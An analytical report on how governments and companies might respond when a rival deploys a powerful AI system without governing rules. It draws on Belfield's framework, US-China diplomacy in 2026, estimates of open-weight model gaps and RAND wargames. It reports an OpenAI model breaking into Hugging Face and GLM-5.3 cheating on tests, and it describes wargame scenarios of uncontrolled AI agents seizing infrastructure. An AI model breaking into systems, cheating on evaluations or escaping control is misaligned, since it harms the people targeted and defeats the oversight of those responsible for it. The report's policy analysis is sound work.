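# How States and Companies Can Respond When a Rival Deploys a Powerful AI System Before Rules Exist

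## The situation: a rival deploys a powerful AI system and no rules bind it

A state or company competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) may deploy a powerful system before any law or treaty governs it. Its rivals can then wait, acquire the same capability, defend themselves, disrupt the system or seek an agreement. Most writing on the subject describes China deploying first and the United States having to respond. The reasoning should also hold with the roles reversed, and some of it applies to companies.

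Suppose an intelligence service learns that a foreign competitor has begun using an AI system that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them faster than the service's own country can repair them. Some of the flaws are in programs that banks and power stations depend on. No treaty forbids the system, the competitor broke none of its own laws by deploying it, and nobody in the service's government knows how the competitor would respond to a counter-attack.

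Part of this has already happened. Anthropic, an American AI developer, built a model named Mythos that is unusually good at finding such flaws. The Daily Signal article *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported in May 2026 that the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their systems, and planned to do the same with smaller ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a "smooth transition". His government could consult the developer because it was American. The intelligence service in the example lacks that advantage, and Beijing's situation looked much more like the one in the example.

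Here, deployment means using an AI system in a way that affects the world, as opposed to developing it. The rival is the actor that deploys first, and the responder is the one that must decide what to do about it.

### The rival AI deployment problem

In 2022 the AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield named the responder's choice the "rival AI deployment problem". It arises when an actor has highly convincing evidence that a rival has a more than 75% chance of being able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and the actor fears for its own values or interests. Belfield reversed a question from Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who had asked how a laboratory or government should behave when it is itself close to building such a system. OpenAI's charter contains a similar condition with a lower threshold. The company promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting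 it if that project came close to success, for example if it had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

Belfield defines deployment broadly, as either releasing a system from a closed environment or carrying out its recommendations, so a government that secretly consults a model and acts on its advice has deployed it. He also counts starting a training run that will probably produce advanced AI. Most people would call that development, and counting it as deployment means the moment of decision comes earlier.

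One of Belfield's four assumptions was that advanced AI arrives abruptly, as a single system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly that it matches people at most intellectual work. He thought a gradual arrival more plausible but chose the abrupt one because it makes the tensions sharper. He also assumed that states, not companies or universities, are the main players. That assumption only partly fits 2026. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the two superpowers and another among about five companies, or perhaps only two.

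Belfield next assumes that some states will feel threatened by a rival's deployment, and later events support this. When he wrote, almost no policymaker worried about advanced AI, but four years later the American and Chinese presidents were discussing it at summits.

The most troublesome assumption is that the responder knows how far the rival has got. Belfield listed precedents in which states misjudged a rival's progress. The speed of the Soviet atomic bomb project surprised the United States in the 1940s, and Western intelligence missed the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s. American analysts also overestimated both the German bomb project and the Soviet missile force of the late 1950s. An AI project may be even harder to judge, because a rival can hide it in data centres that run many other things. A responder can therefore overlook a real deployment or react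 to one that is not close to happening.

Given all this, Belfield saw three possible responses:

- Acquiescence. The responder accepts that the rival will deploy. This avoids conflict but leaves the rival alone to decide how carefully to test the system and what to use it for. There are precedents: the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it acquired first the atomic and then the hydrogen bomb.
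- Agreement before deployment. The two sides settle when and how the system may go into use, including the safety tests it must pass and the purposes that are off limits. The trouble is that each side needs convincing evidence that the other is keeping its word.
- Threat of coercion. The responder threatens sanctions, covert operations or, at the extreme, military strikes. It can do this without anyone's consent, but Belfield expected sanctions and sabotage to delay a determined rival more than stop it, and a failed measure tempts the responder to try a harsher one.

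He thought the agreement the least bad of the three.

### When the system is already in use

Belfield's two years leave time to negotiate an agreement before deployment. The flaw-finding system has already been deployed. The two sides can still negotiate, but over limits on a system that one of them already has and may be profiting from.

A deployed system can also be hard to destroy because it can be copied. Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and enough computing power can run it. The rival may run the system in several places at once and keep backups elsewhere, and a third party may have stolen the weights, so destroying one data centre might achieve very little. But the responder also has more chances to steal a model that runs in many places.

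Once the rival's system is deployed, the responder's advisers have evidence as well as forecasts. They can examine break-ins, count the flaws that the system exploits and see which repairs hold. But they cannot tell from the damage alone who caused it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Hugging Face discovered the intrusion but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward, which a hostile state would have had no reason to do.

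How little time a country has to respond depends on the AI system. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), AsiaOne reported a warning from experts in a US-China dialogue that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The country in the opening example would probably have longer, but hardly long enough to build a data centre or ratify a treaty, so in the first weeks it would mostly have to rely on what it already has.

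### Three meanings of "no rules"

"No rules" can mean that the rivals have no treaty with each other, that no domestic law covers the system, or that the two sides have no shared understanding of which responses are acceptable. A treaty would give the responder commitments to hold the rival to. A domestic law might restrain the rival's companies, but the responder could not enforce it. A shared understanding would help the responder predict how the rival will interpret its next move.

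As of early December 2026, the United States and China had no AI treaty. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's staff (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, reproduced both governments' wording, which is nearly identical except that the American version says "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs but said the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also noted that the leaders parted without a formal AI agreement.

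The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI and Xi Jinping asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later Bessent announced that the two men had nonetheless agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. In the same interview, he referred to both "any military decisions" and "no major military operation" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The difference matters for the flaw-finding system, since a stream of small intrusions might never count as a major operation. On either reading, the understanding concerns who gives the order and does not limit what either country can deploy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

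In May, Bessent told CNBC that he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, The Daily Signal reported. If he is right, a responder that has fallen behind cannot count on talks, and that would include the United States if China took the lead.

Domestic law varies, and the European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* Ferguson doubts that the law will have much effect, because Europe really has only one AI company, France's Mistral. That objection seems too strong for commercial models, since the Act also covers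 foreign companies that sell in Europe. But the Act doesn't cover the opening example, because it exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

Rivalry with China is one reason the United States has no binding federal rules for AI. Ferguson argues that the federal government consciously decided not to regulate. The White House's legislative framework, published in March 2026, asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI. In May, Trump postponed an order on voluntary review of new models, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The weaker version he signed on 2 June asks some companies to submit powerful models to the government 30 days before release.

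On 29 September, AI companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary commitments, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* in November 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord itself would give a court no grounds to stop a company from abandoning it.

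China has regulated generative AI services for the public since 2023. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a system, according to the news site ifeng (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, November 2026). There is no sign yet of how these plans would treat a system that the Chinese state runs for itself.

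Rules about how to respond are the least developed. The law on the use of force applies in principle to states' responses, but officials cannot use it to predict whether the other side will treat the theft of a model, for example, as ordinary spying or as an attack. The proposed American-Chinese channel for AI incidents might eventually help. Its usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987, which keep a line open day and night (Al-Sayed, 2026, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks...*). On 18 November, Al-Sayed still described establishing an American-Chinese equivalent as something the presidents might discuss. A day earlier, EconoTimes had found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,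 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

How people judge the Hugging Face break-in depends heavily on whose AI system did it. Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told *The Washington Post*, as quoted in Nonzero, that the same act by a Chinese model "would be considered an act of cyberwarfare". A Chinese official could reasonably ask how Washington would want Beijing to treat an American model that broke into a Chinese company.

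### Why rules may come only after a crisis

RAND, an American research organisation that advises on public policy, does not expect the United States to close these gaps in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI could have very large effects, but the form they will take is very uncertain, and experts do not agree on what AGI is. A government can therefore hardly write most of its policy beforehand, and is more likely to make it in response to crises and particular incidents. It can still plan for contingencies early, which is why RAND rehearses such crises with players in the roles of senior American officials.

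RAND's claim is an argument from uncertainty, and the exercises did not test it. American policy in 2026 fits it reasonably well. The president shelved even a voluntary review in May, and the September announcements came after weeks of public calls for stricter regulation. Europe fits it badly. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, two years before the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models, so early legislation is possible. But RAND's claim is about the United States, and a responder there should still expect to choose among its options before the rules exist.

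Belfield's three responses do not quite cover those options. He gave defence no place of its own, and he put stealing the rival's model under coercion, although a thief who wants to run the model may leave the rival's copy untouched. Separating these leaves five:

- The responder can wait, which means accepting the deployment for now and watching what it does.
- It can acquire a capability equal to the rival's by building, buying, copying or stealing it.
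- It can defend itself with measures that reduce the harm the rival's system can do, without touching that system.
- It can disrupt the rival's system, or something the system depends on, by denying, slowing, damaging or destroying it.
- It can seek an agreement with the rival on how either of them may use such systems.

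## How to judge whether the rival's lead matters

Before choosing among these options, the responder has to estimate how much the rival's lead matters. A first-mover advantage is any benefit that comes from deploying before others, and it may be small or brief. For example, a bank has one if it deploys a better fraud detector a month before its competitors. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. It would justify much more drastic responses, so a responder that mistakes an ordinary head start for a decisive advantage may start a conflict over a lead of a few months.

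Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might bring a first-mover advantage through a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was a system that could exploit holes in an enemy's cyber defences well enough to allow a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a nuclear term for a first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, was less cautious, writing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

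Researchers at RAND describe a slower route, which they call decisive economic advantage. A state with an early lead in AGI uses its systems, reinvests the gains in better ones and pulls further ahead each time, until other states can hardly catch up. A state or company that watches only for new weapons could miss this growing economic lead.

### The argument for acting at once

The case for an urgent response depends on four premises:

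- The system can do what the responder fears.
- The rival can convert that capability into military or economic power.
- The lead will last longer than the conversion takes.
- The responder can see all this in time.

Test results can be misleading evidence of a rival's capability. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model carried out some multistage attacks but also cheated to reach correct answers. Good scores may also be a poor guide to how well a model does ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own office, with about the same context a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that no model reliably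 met Epoch's standards. The best did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at designing experiments and interpreting results.

Such findings go out of date quickly. The same newsletter reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy game to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic setting. The rival may also have a stronger model that it has not released.

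Responders can also mislead themselves by imagining what a rival's system might do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that if planners may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, no defence will ever look adequate and the only rational policy is to destroy all AGI work everywhere. He therefore asks what even a very advanced system could not do. For instance, it could not predict which of several routes an army will take if the general chooses by tossing coins in private.

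### From capability to power

Even if a rival's system works as feared, the rival has to put it to use. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring the United States or China geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply the technology to particular tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means, and sometimes this would prove unworkable.

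CNAS lists five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over what people around the world read and believe
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which the system acts against its owner's intentions
- political effects that follow from the other changes

These mechanisms work at different speeds. The flaw-finding system in the opening example is a military capability that the rival can use within days, while economic growth would probably take years to change the balance between two large countries. Loss of control could weaken the leader, but it could also harm the responder, so the responder has reason to worry about a badly tested system even if the rival gains nothing from it.

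CNAS also divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, or both have it. The responder's problem is hardest in the middle two, but CNAS warns that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. CNAS calls the framework "informed speculation", and it works better as a checklist than as a forecast. An adviser who says the rival's system threatens the country should be able to say by which mechanism and how soon.

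Fearon objects to the military mechanism, arguing that nuclear weapons already limit what any lead can achieve. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To escape that limit, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroys every enemy nuclear weapon or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores all at once, in an operation nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The target could add decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce the United States or China.

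Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, but nuclear deterrence doesn't protect a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally, and it doesn't protect companies. It also does little to prevent a stream of small intrusions, because no government would credibly threaten nuclear war over them. Fearon acknowledges that a state could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least briefly, if it alone could fix every vulnerability in its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems. He is unsure whether that is realistic.

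### Comparing the lead with the time needed to use it

Suppose the responder can match the rival's system in six months, but the rival needs nine months to turn that system into an advantage. The rival then loses its lead three months before it can use it. If the responder instead needs nine months and the rival six, the rival alone holds the advantage for three months.

The answer can change if the responder notices the deployment late or needs time to put its own system to use.

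| Situation | Responder ready | Rival ready | Rival's time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder matches in 6 months, rival converts in 9 | Month 6 | Month 9 | None |
| Responder matches in 9 months, rival converts in 6 | Month 9 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| As in the first row, but the responder notices 4 months late | Month 10 | Month 9 | 1 month |
| As in the first row, but the responder needs 9 more months to use its system | Month 15 | Month 9 | 6 months |

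The last row matters most for large military and economic projects. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, suppliers, exercises and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. These requirements slow both the rival and the responder. A matching model is enough to cancel the lead only where the responder can use it almost at once, for instance to find flaws in its own software before the rival exploits them.

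A three-month lead may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the rival can do in that time and whether the effects last. A spy who copies a database in March still has the data in June, even if the responder has caught up by then. The rival also keeps developing new systems, so a responder can match each one and still be behind. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models (those that a company keeps on its own computers) keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

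In cybersecurity, Anthropic had a lead of about five months and was able to use it well. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it calls the first model able to build sophisticated, complete cyber exploits by itself. Because it expected others to catch up, Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong capabilities and that anyone could download it. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch's scores also place the two models fairly close together. A hostile state with the same lead could have used those vulnerabilities for attacks.

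### How large the gaps are now

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

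This method measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to catch up. The result also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure grew to 93 only because 29 days passed.

In cybersecurity the gap looks larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most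 of 2025. Because the two organisations use different tests, their figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. Either government may have access to something better than its companies have published. Still, the figures give a rough idea of when almost anyone with enough computing power can get a capability, including a responder with no AI industry of its own.

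Extending such trends into the future is risky. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated from the shrinking gap to forecast that an open model equal to the best closed models would appear on 3 December 2026 (Dborin, in *Prediction*). On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

### Why a gap in scores is not a gap in power

The measured gap between leader and follower depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or tune their models to them. A state or company that relies on public scores may therefore underestimate how far behind a follower is.

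How the lead is described also matters. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months was for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the same model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Both assessments can be true, because AI is advancing so fast that a few months can make a significant difference.

Two countries with equally good models may also be able to run very different numbers of copies. About 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If both ran the same model on all of that hardware, the United States could run roughly seven copies for every Chinese one. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a model that could supply the equivalent of a million top programmers,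 but a state with the model's weights and too few chips would get far fewer.

Wide use of AI may matter more than benchmark scores or chips. JPMorganChase's research centre describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring strategic advantage, and China as betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems. If the Chinese bet is right, the United States could lead every benchmark and still fall behind in factories and ports, so Beijing would have less reason to worry about American scores.

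A system can also do serious harm with no lead at all. In a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues explain that it did this by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. The danger there came from how slowly the fixes spread, and a better American model did not protect anyone still running the old version.

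### Three misjudged rivals

All of these comparisons depend on Belfield's assumption that the responder knows roughly how far along the rival is. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that AI has no visible indicators comparable to missile counts. Even with weapons that are easier to count, governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals, as two of Belfield's precedents show.

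The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) say in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that this was at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected. Five years seems slightly too high, since the 1948 CIA memorandum they cite gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. But the United States had still badly overestimated how long its monopoly would last, and the shock helped push it to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

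The American nuclear monopoly is a useful test of whether a technological lead gives a country a decisive strategic advantage. For four years only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union, which tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in that time. The United States had few bombs at first, and its leaders were unwilling to start another world war to exploit their lead.

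The missile gap was the opposite error. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American officials and politicians feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed gap in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence reduced its estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build many times that number of missiles.

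The case closest to the present one is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Within days, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether advanced AI still needed so many expensive chips. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the model shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had been following Chinese papers and patents. Policymakers had assumed that export controls on advanced chips would keep China from building competitive models, but Chinese engineers had tailored their software to the hardware they could get.

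A more specific warning had come a month earlier, in December 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives DeepSeek's previous model, V3, a composite score of 94.1 for that month, almost equal to the 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Nearly two years later, the alarm looks partly justified. China could indeed build strong models despite the controls, and Chinese companies now make the best open-weight ones. But R1 did not put China in the lead. Raschka calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the best closed model when it came out, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so by his measure China's open models have since come closer. The LessWrong analysis, however, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Neither analysis found that the best open-weight models had overtaken the closed ones.

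In all three cases, the responder acted on its beliefs about the rival. Karl Mueller of RAND argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to win might even launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a future shift in power rather than an imminent attack. Players in Two Moonshots, one of the RAND exercises on AGI crises reported by Smith and colleagues, had to diagnose this kind of threat themselves.

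### When to wait

A responder can reasonably wait if it can counter the rival's system faster than the rival can put it to use, and if any harm in the meantime would be tolerable and reversible. Suppose the rival claims its AI will double the output of its arms factories. New production lines take a long time to build, and satellites can observe some of the work. The responder loses little by taking a few months to check the claim, and may avoid an expensive programme or a dangerous confrontation.

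A country can also compete by waiting. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first and expecting China to be better at using it. Attacking those companies would then be counterproductive, since China would want to learn from their work.

Waiting is a poor response to the flaw-finding system, because the rival can start using it within days. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026 became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also sees the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the response is working, as more people join the repair effort. But those teams had to exist beforehand, so a responder that delays all preparation until it is certain of the threat may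 have no one to send.

The greater danger is that the lead compounds. If the rival's system helps it build the next one, the six months the responder needs to catch up may become nine and then fifteen, as in RAND's account of decisive economic advantage. By waiting, the responder can also lose its chance of an agreement before deployment, and disrupting the system gets harder as copies spread.

The responder should therefore decide in advance what would make it stop waiting. CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and set performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. For the flaw-finding system, a threshold might be the first confirmed intrusion into a power station, or a month in which the rival finds new flaws faster than the responder can repair them. The responder would also need to choose who checks the evidence, since in 2025 many AI researchers already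 knew about what surprised the policymakers.

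## What players chose in wargames

Governments have rarely had to respond in public to a rival's AI deployment, so researchers run wargames in which people respond to invented crises. Most are tabletop exercises, in which players discuss a scripted crisis and decide what to do. In the exercise closest to the opening example, players preferred to acquire or disrupt the rival's model and to build an equivalent. In other exercises, players' choices depended on how valuable they thought a lead was, or on whom they blamed for an attack.

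### How RAND runs its exercises

Much of the evidence comes from RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. Smith and colleagues ask players to represent the interests of their assigned office without imitating anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting.

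The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world much like the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, they receive new information, usually bad. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first recommendation, and some groups discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

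Notetakers record what the players say. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario to find the judgments the discussion depended on and the capabilities and plans that players wished they had. The analysts sometimes report how many groups raised a point, but they don't hold a vote. Because the format is short and requires no preparation, RAND can run one scenario with many groups.

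Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run took two hours, so that is about 700 player seats, or 13 to 14 per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

### A sudden Chinese deployment

On 9 March 2026, RAND published its findings from six runs of a scenario called Cyber Surprise. In the scenario, China suddenly deploys an AI system for cyber operations, and the players must decide how the United States should respond. The intelligence service in the opening example faces nearly the same problem.

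The players preferred to acquire or disrupt the Chinese model and to build an American equivalent. They did not settle how to deal with allies or what to disclose. An ally's banks might have the same flaws as American ones, but warning them would increase the risk of a leak. Telling software companies which flaws to repair could also reveal how much the United States knew about the Chinese system.

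The measures players preferred are hard to combine. A spy copying a model has to stay unnoticed, but an attack on the same computers would probably prompt the owner to cut off the spy's access. A government that wanted to do both would have to copy the model first, and the rival could keep using it in the meantime. Building an equivalent model avoids this conflict but takes longer.

Belfield, by contrast, thought an agreement was the least bad response. Timing may explain part of the difference, since he imagined up to two years of warning, while these players faced a system already in use. The format may also have encouraged action, because people with two hours to advise a president may feel that "wait and watch" is a poor answer even when it is right.

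The summary of these results reports what the players tended to prefer, but not how many held those preferences, whether all six groups agreed or how the players expected to gain access to the model. It therefore doesn't show that American officials generally favour stealing or sabotaging a rival's system.

The roles were reversed a month after RAND published the findings, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Beijing had to decide how to respond to an American model. If Chinese officials had reasoned like the players, they would have tried to steal or disrupt Mythos while Chinese companies built their own models. Washington would surely have considered theft or disruption hostile. The Chinese company Z.ai did build its own model, GLM-5.3.

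### How much a lead seemed to be worth

Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, begins before anyone has AGI. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

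*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. The players first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims, namely the 12-month timeline implied by the Chinese plan and the company's announcement. They then debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended more capital and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. In this report's terms, these are all ways to acquire the capability by building it.

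The players' most consequential disagreement was over whether AGI would bring a first-mover advantage. Those who expected one wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its normal procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Some worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity, and they wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Others put safety first and would have given up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

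Players' definition of AGI mattered too, because it determined how much time they thought they had. Someone who calls a model AGI once it passes a set of tests might conclude that the race is over, while someone who expects AGI to run factories and laboratories might see years of work ahead.

These players drew different conclusions from the same briefing, which fits Mueller's point that leaders' beliefs matter. But the exercise can't show that the belief caused the choice. A player who already wanted to confront China may have accepted the idea of a decisive lead because it supported doing so. RAND could test this by telling some groups that the lead will last and others that it will soon disappear, then comparing what they recommend.

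### Whom the players blamed

In Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots, the players know who the rival is. Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker. The attack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks.

All four groups tried to work out who was responsible for the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before it spread further.

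In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents (systems that act on their own) that no one controlled and that had begun taking over factories. All four groups now considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a private channel to Beijing to be in place before such a crisis. A group that had spent the first week preparing to fight China would have made that cooperation much harder.

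Uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive and preventive action. But they also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles.

They were much less sure how to fight the agents themselves. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also did not know whether the government could shut down only the most dangerous machines, or which infrastructure to disconnect first. Companies own most of the relevant systems, and some of the robots may have come from abroad.

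The Hugging Face break-in showed that attribution is a real problem. In the exercise, however, the players learn who was responsible after a week and can rely on that answer. A real government might still have several suspects by then.

### Viruses and open-weight models

A copy of the rival's system may be more useful to a responder in some fields than in others. In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the scenario with 119 participants. Participants wanted better biological surveillance and early warning more than any other capability. In Cyber Surprise, by contrast, players preferred to acquire or disrupt the rival's model.

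The kind of threat may explain the difference. A government can use a copied cyber model to find flaws in its own software, but a copied weapon design does not by itself protect anyone from infection. The comparison is loose, however, because it sets a list of needed capabilities against a choice of response. The players in Viral Uplift also debated whether AI was transforming biological threats or merely adding to them, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They identified the thresholds for escalation and deterrence as another key issue.

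Exercises in Europe raised a different difficulty, that of acting against a company the government itself had backed. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state had publicly supported and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that ministers could not act against the developer without admitting their own failure and damaging a strategic asset. A government that receives a foreign request to restrain its leading AI company could face the same problem.

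In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model with equivalent capabilities and few safeguards. The ministers lose the leverage they had over FlowGPT. Once copies of a rival's system have spread, a state or company can achieve little by threatening the developer or bargaining with it, and defence becomes more important.

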